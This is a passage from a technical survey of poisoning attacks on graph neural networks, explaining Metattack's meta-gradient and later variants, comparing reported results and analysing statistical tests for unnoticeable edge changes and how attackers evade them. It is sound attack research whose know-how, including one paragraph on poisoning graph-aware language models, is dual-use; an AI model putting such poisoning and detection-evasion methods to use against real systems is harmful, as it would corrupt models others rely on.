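The surrogate starts from random weights θ₀ and trains by gradient descent with step size α:

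θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train( f_θt(A) ).

Write L for the loss the attacker wants to raise, which is L_train or L_self. After T steps, L depends on A in two ways. The trained model averages features over A when it makes its predictions, and the weights θ_T are themselves a result of training on A. The chain rule gives one term for each:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂f · ( ∂f/∂A + ∂f/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA ).

This is the meta-gradient. The direct term, ∂f/∂A, is all that an attacker on a fixed model needs. The other term passes through the weights, and its last factor comes from differentiating the training rule one step at a time:

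dθ_(t+1)/dA = (I − α H_t) · dθ_t/dA − α · ∂²L_train/∂θ∂A.

H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights at step t. The random starting weights don't depend on the graph, so dθ₀/dA = 0. At each step, the last term adds the graph's new influence on the weights, and the factor (I − αH_t) carries forward its influence from earlier steps.

A toy model shows how much the weight term can matter. Its output is aθ, where θ is the only weight and a stands for an edge. The target is 1, the loss is ½(aθ − 1)², and training takes one step of size 0.5 from θ = 0 with a = 1. The gradient for θ is a(aθ − 1), which is −1 at the start, so training moves θ to 0.5. For any other value of a, it would move θ to 0.5a. The output after training is therefore 0.5a², and the derivative of the loss with respect to a is

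a(0.5a² − 1) = −0.5 at a = 1.

If the attacker instead treats θ = 0.5 as a constant, the output is 0.5a and the derivative is

0.5(0.5a − 1) = −0.25 at a = 1.

The simpler calculation misses the half of the effect that comes through training. It also underestimates the effect of a larger change. Lowering a to 0.5 raises the loss after training from 0.125 to 0.383, but the loss would reach only 0.281 if θ were held at 0.5.

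### From the gradient to edge flips

A gradient can't update the graph directly, since that would give almost every pair of nodes a small fractional edge. Metattack uses it to score whole flips:

S(u,v) = dL/da_uv · (1 − 2a_uv).

For a missing edge, a_uv is 0 and the score is the gradient itself, because adding the edge raises a_uv. For an existing edge, the score is the gradient times −1, because removing the edge lowers a_uv, which increases the loss if the gradient is negative. Additions and removals can therefore be compared by the same score.

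The whole attack, in its Meta-Self form, runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and store the pseudo-labels.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph. Zügner and Günnemann use 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum.
3. Compute the meta-gradient of L_self for every pair of nodes and turn it into scores.
4. Make the permitted flip with the highest score.
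5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The pseudo-labels stay the same throughout, while the weights change in every round.

Metattack therefore relies on gradients, which introduce an error that Nettack avoids by scoring candidates exactly. Exact scoring in Metattack would require a separate training run for each candidate, and Cora-ML has nearly four million pairs of nodes.

### Memory, time and the cheaper variants

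The attack computes a gradient for every entry of the N × N adjacency matrix, even though most entries are zero, and stores the weights from every training step. It therefore needs O(N² + T·|θ|) memory, where T is the number of training steps and |θ| is the number of weights. Each meta-gradient takes O(T·N²) time. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary GPU can handle about 20,000 nodes.

They test two kinds of shortcut, both borrowed from research on meta-learning, where the aim is to train models that learn new tasks quickly. The first-order approximation keeps only the direct term, which in the toy model gives −0.25. The other shortcut adds up direct gradients along the whole training run:

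Σ_t [ λ ∇_A L_train( f_θt(A) ) + (1 − λ) ∇_A L_self( f_θt(A) ) ],

with each θ_t treated as a constant. Setting λ to 1 gives A-Meta-Train, 0 gives A-Meta-Self and 0.5 gives A-Meta-Both. In the toy model there is only one training step to add up, so the result is −0.25 again.

The sum doesn't recover the weight term, and Zügner and Günnemann say that the sum has no direct connection to the exact formula. They justify it with the intuition that an edge is probably harmful, whatever the final weights are, if it raises the loss at many points during training. With the sum, the attacker no longer has to store the training run or compute second derivatives, but still needs the N² part of the memory.

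Training the surrogate for fewer steps also saves time. With 10 steps instead of 100, Meta-Self made a GCN misclassify more nodes on Cora-ML (29.7% rather than 24.5%) but fewer on Citeseer (29.9% rather than 34.6%) and PolBlogs (17.4% rather than 22.5%).

### Results with 5% of the edges

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes in Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They attacked five random splits and trained each victim model ten times per attack. Their main baseline is DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), which chooses at random between removing an edge within a class and adding one between classes. DICE uses the true labels of all nodes, including the test nodes, so it has more information than Metattack.

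The table gives the misclassification rate (%) of a GCN retrained after each attack flips 5% of the edges. Higher values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
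| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack with true test labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

Meta-Self is the strongest realistic attack on all three graphs. On Cora-ML, its 399 flips produce about 200 additional errors among the 2,529 unlabelled nodes. On Citeseer, a GCN trained on the poisoned graph is less accurate than a logistic regression that ignores the links and uses only the words in each paper.

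The first-order attack is weaker than DICE on every graph. It uses the same surrogate and greedy search as Meta-Self, so Meta-Self's advantage over it comes from following the training process. The A-Meta variants recover much of that advantage, but the amount varies by graph. A-Meta-Both is close to Meta-Self on PolBlogs but barely lowers accuracy on Citeseer. Zügner and Günnemann dropped A-Meta-Self from the main comparison because it was slightly weaker than A-Meta-Both in an earlier test.

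In the last row, the attacker knows the true labels of the test nodes, which is impossible in practice. Knowing them helps the attack on PolBlogs but not on the two citation graphs. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore seem to weaken Meta-Self only a little, at least at this budget.

Metattack's effect depends heavily on its budget. With 1% of the edges, Meta-Self raises the GCN's misclassification rate only from 16.6% to 17.0% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 29.2% on Citeseer. With 10%, it raises the rate to 34.5% on Cora-ML and 38.6% on Citeseer, and Meta-Train overtakes it on Cora-ML with 37.3%.

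Transfer to other models is less reliable. At 5%, Meta-Self raises the misclassification rate of Column Network from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML and from 7.6% to 17.9% on PolBlogs. DeepWalk's rate rises from 5.3% to 59.0% on PolBlogs, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. But on Citeseer, Meta-Self leaves DeepWalk's rate almost unchanged (34.8% before, 34.6% after), while DICE raises it to 39.1%.

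Zügner and Günnemann also turned Nettack into a global attack by picking a random unlabelled target node for each flip and considering every edge in the graph. This was too slow for Cora-ML and PolBlogs. On Citeseer it gave a GCN misclassification rate of 31.9%, between the rates for DICE and Meta-Self.

When the attacker could see only 30% of the nodes and had a 10% budget, Metattack raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer. In another experiment, letting the attacker change features as well as edges made the attack slightly weaker on Citeseer. With 10% changes, the misclassification rate was 37.2%, against 38.6% when only edges were changed. Zügner and Günnemann attribute this to the budget counting a feature change the same as an edge flip, although a flip usually has a larger effect.

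### The damage is in the trained weights

Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a poisoned version with 25% of its edges changed, then tested each model on the other's graph. The model trained on the clean graph reached 83% accuracy on the poisoned graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. The model trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52% on the clean graph. Almost all the harm therefore comes from what the model learns during training, so cleaning the graph afterwards without retraining would recover little accuracy.

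The four-node path can reproduce this. Nodes in class A have the feature +1, nodes in class B have the feature −1, and the surrogate has a single weight w. A node's score is w times its average under Â², and a positive score means class A. Only nodes 1 and 4 are labelled. On the clean path, the averages for nodes 1 to 4 are 0.621, 0.371, −0.371 and −0.621, so training makes w positive and the model classifies every node correctly.

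Now flip all six pairs, which is far more than any realistic budget but easy to follow. The graph becomes the path 3-1-4-2, and the averages become

−0.037, 0.213, −0.213, 0.037.

Node 1, the labelled example of class A, now has a negative average, and node 4, the labelled example of class B, has a positive one. Training therefore makes w negative, and the model misclassifies nodes 2 and 3. The same w would misclassify all four nodes on the clean path. A positive w from clean training would still classify nodes 2 and 3 correctly on the poisoned graph.

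### Which edges Metattack flips

On Cora-ML, 80.8% of Meta-Self's flips are insertions. Of all flips, 71.4% add an edge between classes and 15.3% remove one within a class, so most work against homophily. This can't fully explain the attack's strength, because every DICE flip does the same and DICE is much weaker. Zügner and Günnemann also compared path lengths, degrees and the centrality of the inserted edges, and found only a slight preference for distant nodes of low degree. They left open what makes the edges so harmful.

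Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, found a much clearer pattern by checking which nodes have labels. On Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled and a 5% budget, Meta-Self made 182.5 flips on average. Of these, 177.5 were between a labelled and an unlabelled node, 4.5 were between two labelled nodes, and only 0.5 were between two unlabelled ones. By contrast, about two thirds of the flips made by projected gradient descent (PGD) were between two unlabelled nodes. PGD gives every pair of nodes a flip probability between 0 and 1 and optimises all of them together by gradient steps, without differentiating through training.

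The weight term explains the difference. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, so an edge can change the weights only if it changes the averages of labelled nodes. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by freezing the surrogate's weights, which removes the term. The flips then spread out over the graph, but the attack became much weaker, so the term that makes Metattack strong also concentrates its flips on labelled nodes.

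Their own attack, Metacon, keeps the weight term and also uses unlabelled nodes to train the surrogate. It adds a loss that trains the surrogate to make similar predictions on the graph and on a randomly altered copy of it. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the better of its two versions lowered a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer to 63.9%, compared with 65.9% for Meta-Self. On Cora-ML the two were within a point of each other. The bias seems real, but removing it makes the attack only modestly stronger.

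### Budget spent on nodes that are already wrong

Cross-entropy is a poor measure of misclassification. A misclassified node counts as one error whether the model gives its true class a probability of 0.4 or 0.01, but its cross-entropy keeps growing as that probability falls. An attacker who maximises total cross-entropy can therefore keep raising it by attacking a node that is already misclassified.

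Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, trace this to the derivative of the logarithm. If a node's pseudo-label has probability q, cross-entropy multiplies the node's contribution to the edge gradient by 1/q. A node with q = 0.1 gets a weight of 10 and a node with q = 0.4 gets a weight of 2.5, although the first is almost certainly misclassified already. Their attack, GraD, replaces log q with q, which removes the 1/q weight.

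The effect is easiest to see in how strongly a node's loss responds to changes in its class scores. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, derive this response as 2(1 − q) for cross-entropy and 2q(1 − q) for GraD:

| Probability of the pseudo-label | Cross-entropy | GraD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

Cross-entropy directs the attack to nodes the model already misclassifies, while GraD directs it to nodes near the model's decision boundary, where one edge flip is most likely to change the predicted class.

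In the 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues, GraD lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.4% with a 5% budget, against 75.8% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer the figures were 55.8% and 60.4%, and on PolBlogs 69.5% and 75.8%. GraD's advantage was smaller on Cora-ML, at 75.0% against 76.2%. GraD needed no extra time, taking 200 seconds on Cora against 210 for Meta-Self.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, had already reported the same waste in attacks on trained models. On large graphs, they often saw cross-entropy rise while accuracy did not change. They argued that a better loss should give no reward for nodes that are already misclassified and should favour nodes close to the decision boundary. Cross-entropy computed only over correctly classified nodes meets the first condition, and in a greedy attack on PubMed it reduced accuracy by twice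 as much as ordinary cross-entropy.

The same loss hardly helped PGD. Once a node crosses the boundary, it stops contributing to the gradient, so the flips that moved it lose weight when the attack trims its changes to fit the budget, and the node moves back. Geisler and colleagues solved this with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which still gives a small reward for pushing a node safely past the boundary and then levels off.

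### Noise from the surrogate's starting weights

AtkSE, the 2022 attack by Liu and colleagues that averages gradients over several stages of a flip, also deals with randomness in the surrogate. Metattack trains a new surrogate from different random weights for every flip. Liu and colleagues retrained the surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradient for two edges. The more harmful edge had the higher gradient on average, about 0.007 against 0.004, but the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run can rank the edges in the wrong order.

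Averaging over many surrogates would fix this but take many times the computation. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the accumulated gradient from earlier rounds to each new gradient. This works because the graph changes by only one edge per round. AtkSE also averages over five copies of the graph with slight noise in the node features.

With a 5% budget, AtkSE lowered a GCN's accuracy to 73.7% on Cora and 74.0% on Cora-ML, about two points lower than Meta-Self did on each. When Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the accumulated gradient weakened the attack most. On Cora, accuracy rose to 75.2% without it and to 74.6% without the sampling along the flip. The random starting weights seem to matter at least as much as the error from extrapolating a gradient over a full flip, though the differences are small.

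### Pseudo-labels that go stale

Peng and Xu object to the pseudo-labels. A pseudo-label gives each node one class and hides how sure the surrogate was, and it comes from the clean graph, so it fits the situation less and less as the attack proceeds. Their attack, MetaDist, keeps two surrogates. The "teacher" starts out trained on the clean graph and supplies a full probability distribution p for each unlabelled node. The "student" trains on the current poisoned graph and produces its own distribution q. The attacker looks for flips that drive the two apart, measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

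Σ_c q_c · log( q_c / p_c ), averaged over the unlabelled nodes.

Like GraD's loss, MetaDist's has almost no gradient for nodes on which the student is confident, whether or not it agrees with the teacher. But Peng and Xu found that the nodes GraD misclassifies mostly end up with a confidence of 0.4 to 0.7 in the wrong class, while MetaDist's errors cluster near 1.0. They also credit MetaDist's much larger gradients for its effectiveness, which seems less convincing because the attack always takes the highest-scoring flip, and multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change which flip that is.

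After each round, the teacher takes one training step using the student's gradient. Without any update, its predictions on the poisoned graph would become unreliable. Fully retraining it would make it identical to the student, leaving no difference between the two for the attack to increase.

With a budget of 5% of the edges and a GCN as the victim, MetaDist lowered accuracy the most on all four graphs. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.2% on Cora, from 72.1% to 57.6% on Citeseer, from 95.2% to 68.1% on PolBlogs and from 85.6% to 73.8% on Cora-ML. MetaDist also did best against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Citeseer, Meta-Self lowered the GAT's accuracy only from 73.3% to 73.1%, while MetaDist lowered it to 66.6%.

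The choice of loss explains more of this than the teacher's updates do. Replacing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence with the ordinary one raised accuracy on Citeseer by almost ten points, to 67.4%. Removing the updates instead raised it to 61.5%, slightly worse for the attacker than GraD's 60.5%, even though GraD uses fixed, single-class pseudo-labels.

This fits the older experiment in which Zügner and Günnemann gave Metattack the true test labels and gained little. Correct labels don't fix an attack loss that rewards the wrong nodes. Stale pseudo-labels do seem to weaken the attack, since updating them improved MetaDist by 1.1 to 4.4 points, depending on the graph.

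### How far to trust the comparisons

Each of these attacks beats its predecessors in the paper that introduces it, but the rankings often change when someone else runs the tests. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a retrained GCN lost after each attack flipped 5% of the edges, with Cora first and Citeseer second. Liu and colleagues tested AtkSE and GraD in separate papers but compared both with the same baseline results.

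| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Peng and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 5.9 / 9.5 | 6.7 / 8.0 | 7.5 / 3.8 |
| AtkSE | 8.0 / 10.4 | 4.1 / 1.9 | 5.6 / 7.0 |
| GraD | 10.3 / 14.1 | 6.8 / 7.5 | 13.3 / 11.7 |
| Metacon-D | not tested | 8.3 / 10.0 | 5.9 / 6.8 |
| MetaDist | not tested | not tested | 15.5 / 14.6 |

AtkSE beats Meta-Self in its own paper, loses to it on both graphs in Yoon and colleagues' tests, and beats it on only one of them in Peng and Xu's. GraD's advantage disappears in the middle column and returns in the last, where it is larger on Cora. Metacon-D does worse than Meta-Self on Cora in Peng and Xu's tests. The experiments used different splits and versions of the graphs. Liu and colleagues, for instance, used the full graphs, while Yoon and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each. Randomness in training the surrogates adds more variation.

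The gap between these attacks and the simple baselines is much more stable. In all three sets of tests, DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by less than 1.5 points on both Cora and Citeseer, while nearly every meta-gradient attack lowered it by several times as much. Among the improvements, GraD's change of loss has the best support, because Peng and Xu confirmed the gain independently and the theory behind it matches what Geisler and colleagues saw in a different kind of attack. MetaDist's lead is large, but so far only one paper's tests have shown it.

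### Graphs too large for a dense matrix

Even with these changes, memory use still grows as N². At four bytes per entry, PubMed's adjacency matrix takes 1.56 GB, and an attack that works on the full matrix needs about 20 GB. The matrix alone would take 115 GB for the computer science citation graph that proved too large for Nettack, and 24 TB for a graph of 2.4 million products. The edges in the product graph fit into 2.5 GB.

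Geisler and colleagues avoid the full matrix with Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), a version of PGD that looks at only a small random set of node pairs at a time:

1. Draw a random block of b node pairs and set each pair's flip probability to zero.
2. Run the model on the graph with these partial flips included and compute the gradient for the b pairs only.
3. Raise or lower the probabilities along the gradient, then scale them back so that they add up to no more than Δ.
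4. Throw out the pairs whose probability is zero, draw new random pairs in their place and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the probabilities that remain and draw the final flips from them.

Apart from the memory for the model itself, the attack's memory use grows with the block size b rather than with N². Most node pairs in a large graph never enter a block, but the attack can still succeed because the graph has many harmful flips and the attacker needs only some of them. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as an attack on the full matrix. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary PGD. On larger graphs the block size made more difference, though extra rounds could compensate for a small block.

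Training a model on the computer science citation graph and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. On the product graph, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy below 60%, roughly that of a network that ignores the graph.

These results don't carry over directly to Metattack's setting. Geisler and colleagues mainly study evasion by a white-box attacker, so the weights stay fixed and no gradient passes through training. An attacker can apply the flips before training, and the damage might survive, but the weight-swapping experiment on Cora-ML suggests that the strongest global poisoning works differently.

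Later work combines the two ideas. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) introduces Meta-PGD, which computes meta-gradients on a graph with fractional edges. Metattack commits to one flip per round, so it can't easily undo a bad early flip, whereas Meta-PGD can revise its earlier changes. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) replaces the full matrix in Meta-PGD with PR-BCD's random blocks to attack larger graphs. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the block method to multigraphs, in which two nodes can share several edges, because ordinary PGD would need too much memory on real transaction networks.

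Researchers have extended Metattack's approach beyond node classification with GNNs. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies meta-gradients to models that predict missing edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses graphs poisoned by Metattack to attack language models that take a graph as part of their input. In these attacks, only the component that translates the graph into the language model's input is retrained, so the poisoning can alter far fewer weights than it would in a GCN trained from scratch.

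## Budgets and the tests for unnoticeable changes

Nettack and Metattack both choose their flips from a permitted set, and their results depend on how large that set is. An attacker who could rewrite the whole graph would defeat any model, but the operator would notice at once. For images, researchers limit how far each pixel may change and check the result by eye. A graph with thousands of nodes is too large to check by eye, and an edge is either present or absent, so it can't change by a small amount. Zügner and colleagues therefore limit the number of changes and require the changed graph to pass statistical tests.

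### Counting the changes

Nettack's budget covers edges and features together:

Σ_u Σ_i |X_ui − X′_ui| + Σ_(u<v) |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ.

In Nettack, adding one word to a paper uses as much of the budget as adding one citation. The budget Δ for a target with d edges is d + 2, which grows with d because nodes with more edges are harder to attack. GreatX uses d by default, and the experiments in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* also use d.

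Metattack's budget is 1%, 5% or 10% of the edges in the original graph, which is 79, 399 or 798 flips on Cora-ML. Nettack's budget is large by comparison, since for a single target node with 100 edges it is about a quarter of Metattack's 5% budget for the whole of Cora-ML.

Both budgets count insertions and removals equally, although one can be much harder than the other in practice. About 77 of Metattack's 399 flips on Cora-ML are removals, and each would require deleting a reference from a published paper.

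Nettack requires every edge flip to involve an attacker node. This rule fits citation graphs better than friendship graphs, because a paper can cite another without its author's consent, but the other person has to accept a friendship. Metattack has no attacker nodes and may flip the edge between any two nodes, so its attacker needs write access to the whole graph.

Zügner and Günnemann forbid the attacker from isolating nodes, a rule the Nettack paper doesn't have, but the attacker can still disconnect the graph. On the four-node path, the attacker may not remove edge 1-2, which would isolate node 1, but may remove 2-3, which splits the path into two halves. The rule probably doesn't weaken the attack much, since removing 1-2 was the worst first flip in Nettack's attack on node 1.

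### The degree test

In many real networks the degrees roughly follow a power law, which means that the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α) for some exponent α. Zügner and colleagues argue that two networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart, so the attack must preserve the distribution. Their test works as follows:

1. List the degrees of at least d_min in the original graph and in the changed graph, and pool the two lists into a third.
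2. For each list, with n degrees d_i, estimate the exponent: α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( d_i / (d_min − ½) ).
3. Compute the log-likelihood of each list: l = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln d_i.
4. Combine them: Λ = 2 l(original) + 2 l(changed) − 2 l(pooled).
5. Accept the change if Λ is below about 0.004.

If one power law describes both graphs, a single exponent fits the pooled list almost as well as separate exponents fit the two lists, so Λ stays near 0. Λ grows as the two distributions differ more.

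l depends on the degrees only through n and Σ ln d_i, and a flip changes the degrees of just two nodes, so Nettack can update Λ for each candidate flip in constant time. The paper doesn't give the d_min it uses. DeepRobust, another software library with this test, lets the user choose it.

### Two problems with the formulas

The α in step 2 is the exponent of the power law. The likelihood in step 3 belongs to a power law with exponent α + 1. The two steps therefore use different conventions, and the estimate goes into a formula meant for a number smaller by one. A likelihood that matches step 2 would be

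l = n ln(α − 1) + n(α − 1) ln d_min − α Σ ln d_i.

The mismatch goes back to the source of the test, *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (Bessi, 2015). The estimate of α is an approximation that *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes as valid when the minimum value is large. Low cut-offs, which keep most nodes of a sparse graph in the test, don't meet that condition.

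The other problem is a sign error. Bessi's log-likelihood has a plus before (α + 1) Σ ln d_i, although the product he starts from requires a minus. The 2018 version of the Nettack paper has the same plus. Zügner and colleagues report in their erratum that they corrected the paper and the code in December 2021. Since the code had the error too, the original experiments presumably ran with the wrong sign. DeepRobust's documented code still has the plus.

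### One flip worked by hand

Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes of degree 2 or more, d_min is 2, and the logarithms of those nodes' degrees add up to 1,200, so a typical one has three or four edges. The attacker links a node of degree 2 to a node of degree 3. The number of nodes of degree 2 or more is still 1,000, and the sum rises by ln(3/2) + ln(4/3) = 0.693. The estimate of α falls from 2.2586 to 2.2575, and the pooled estimate is 2.2580. The table gives Λ for the three versions of the formula and the number of flips of this kind that would pass.

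| Likelihood formula | Λ after one flip | Flips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected paper | 0.00058 | 2 |
| Matching conventions | 0.00066 | 2 |
| Original, with the wrong sign | 0.00136 | 1 |

The number of flips is small because Λ grows with the square of the total shift. Under the corrected formula, a third flip of the same kind brings Λ to 0.0052.

The mismatch in conventions makes the test slightly looser than intended. The sign error matters more. With a cut-off of d_min = 2 it makes the test stricter, as in the example, but with d_min = 1 it can make Λ negative for small changes in a sparse graph, and such changes always pass.

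### Why a critical value of 0.95 is strict

If two large, independent samples come from the same power law, Λ follows a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. The usual test rejects a common origin when the p-value is below 0.05, or Λ is above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues reject when the p-value is below 0.95, which lowers the limit on Λ to 0.004. They argue that someone looking for manipulation would accept a high rate of false alarms to avoid missing an attack.

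In the worked example, the sum of log degrees may move by about 1.8 under the strict rule, compared with about 56 under the usual one. Bessi illustrates the test with two samples of 100,000 values drawn from the same power law. The test gives Λ = 0.0065 and a p-value of 0.94, so Bessi correctly concludes that the samples share a distribution, but Nettack's rule would reject them.

However, the 95% false alarm rate only applies to independent samples. An attacked graph is a copy of the original with a few edges changed, so their degree lists are nearly the same and Λ starts at exactly 0. In effect, the test sets a fixed limit on how far the average log degree may drift, so 0.95 isn't the probability of catching an attacker. Computing Λ also requires the clean graph, which a defender who receives only the poisoned one doesn't have.

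### The test on added words

Nettack's feature test applies only when the attacker changes features, not in a pure structure attack. The attacker can always remove a word from a paper, but can add one only if it plausibly belongs with the words already there. Zügner and colleagues chose to test pairs of words because a test on word frequencies would miss two words appearing together for the first time.

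They build a graph of words in which two words share an edge if they occur together in at least one paper. Let S_u be the set of words originally in paper u, and d_j the number of words that have occurred with word j. A random walker starts at a random word in S_u and takes one step. The probability of landing on word i is

p(i | S_u) = (1/|S_u|) · Σ E_ij / d_j, summed over the words j in S_u,

where E_ij is 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise. The attacker may add word i if this probability is more than half of the largest possible value, which a word that has occurred with every word in S_u would reach.

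For example, if a paper has three words that have occurred with 10, 50 and 1,000 others, the largest possible value is (0.1 + 0.02 + 0.001)/3 = 0.040, so the limit is 0.020. A new word that has occurred with only the first of the three scores 0.033 and passes. A new word that has occurred with only the other two scores 0.007 and fails, because occurring with a rare word counts for much more than occurring with a common one.

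The test changes which words Nettack adds. Without it, the attack on neural network papers often added "david", which had never appeared in that class. With it, the most frequent additions included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which had appeared 25 and 28 times. But the test compares each added word only with the paper's original words, so two added words can both pass even if they have never occurred together.

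### What the tests cost the attacker

Both papers report that the tests barely weaken the attacks. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack's effect on the surrogate with and without the tests and found that the constrained attack still succeeded. Without the degree test, Λ kept growing as the attack changed more edges. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack against a GCN on Citeseer with and without the degree test, forbidding isolated nodes in both cases, and found that the test did not significantly weaken the attack. They conclude that attackers should always enforce it.

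The attacks may be subtle, or the test may exclude few useful flips. The formula for Λ somewhat supports the second reading, because shifts in the average log degree can cancel. In the worked example, linking a node of degree 1 to a node of degree 2 adds a low-degree node to the list and slightly lowers the average, giving a Λ of 0.00001. Seven such flips almost exactly undo the increase from one link between nodes of degrees 2 and 3. The degree test therefore sets no limit on the number of flips, and an attacker with many candidates can combine them to keep Λ small.

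The four-node path is an extreme case. The Nettack attack on node 1 adds edge 1-4 and removes 1-2, which leaves the path 2-3-4-1. There are still two nodes of degree 1 and two of degree 2, so Λ is exactly 0, yet the surrogate now misclassifies node 1. The order of the flips can still matter, because Nettack applies the test after each one. After the first flip all four nodes have degree 2, and Λ is 0 if d_min is 2 but about 0.31 if d_min is 1. (The limit of 0.004 is meant for much larger graphs.)

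A global attack can do the same. Removing 1-2 and 3-4 and adding 1-3 and 2-4 gives the path 1-3-2-4. Every node keeps its degree, but all three edges now join nodes of different classes, and the surrogate misclassifies nodes 2 and 3.

### What the degrees leave out

The degree test doesn't use classes or features, so it can't detect a loss of homophily or a link between papers with no words in common. Missing a loss of homophily matters because Metattack mostly adds edges between nodes of different classes. The test also excludes nodes whose degree is below d_min both before and after the attack.

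Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well different properties separate attack edges from original ones. They scored every edge and computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random original edge gets a better score than a random attack edge. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results for Metattack with changes equal to 10% of the edges.

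| Basis of the score | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node degrees | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Feature similarity | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Learned scorer (LEO) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Degrees are of little use for identifying the edges Metattack added to the three citation graphs, but comparing the words of the two papers an edge connects works well. On Chameleon and Squirrel, which lack homophily, degrees work better than features, so no single hand-picked property works as a test on every graph.

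### Attackers who aim at the test

Jo and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could deliberately evade such tests. They examined the likelihood ratio test on degrees and three Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The three compared degrees, clustering coefficients (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other) and node homophily, defined here as the similarity between a node's features and those of its neighbours, which needs no class labels.

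The attacker used PGD on Cora to generate four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed, then greedily added the ones that kept the test score lowest. Across budgets of 4% to 20% of the edges, this cut the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack's effect on accuracy shrank by at most two percentage points, and it grew slightly when the attacker evaded the likelihood ratio test on degrees.

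This is good evidence that the tests are weak, because passing them barely hinders the attacker. Jo and colleagues also report that an attacker who optimises against any of the four tests can change more than 10% of the edges before the result becomes statistically significant. They use the ordinary significance level of 0.05, and Nettack's limit on the test statistic is almost a thousand times lower than the one that level implies. Their finding therefore shows how insensitive the usual version of the test is, but it doesn't show that 10% of the edges could change under Nettack's rule.

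### Other ways to measure a change

*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* proposes the degree assortativity change (DAC). Assortativity, written r, is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It is positive when well-connected nodes tend to link to each other. DAC is the average change in r over a set of attacks on single targets, divided by the original r:

DAC = mean |r_G − r_G′| / r_G.

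The table gives DAC for direct attacks on 1,000 targets, with each attack's budget equal to its target's degree. A smaller DAC means a less noticeable attack.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax | 0.079 | 0.0029 | 0.0042 |
| Nettack | 0.032 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| SGA | 0.034 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |

The paper attributes Nettack's low values to its degree test. However, SGA has no such test, and its values are close to Nettack's, especially on Citeseer. GradArgmax also lacks the test, but its values are at least twice Nettack's in every case. Which edges the search prefers seems to matter at least as much as the test.

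The paper points out that DAC measures the damage only after the attack and takes too much computation to use as a constraint during the search. Dividing by r also makes the value large when r is close to 0, so comparisons between graphs mean little. On the four-node path, r is −0.5 before and after either of the two attacks above, so DAC is 0 for both. The attacks only change the order of the nodes along the path, and a measure that ignores classes and features cannot detect that.

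Tests on homophily address this gap. Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced one for node injection, where the attacker adds new nodes instead of changing existing edges. According to Jo and colleagues, it compares the distribution of node homophily before and after the attack. It is one of the four tests that Jo and colleagues got around on Cora, so adding a homophily constraint doesn't rule out attacks.

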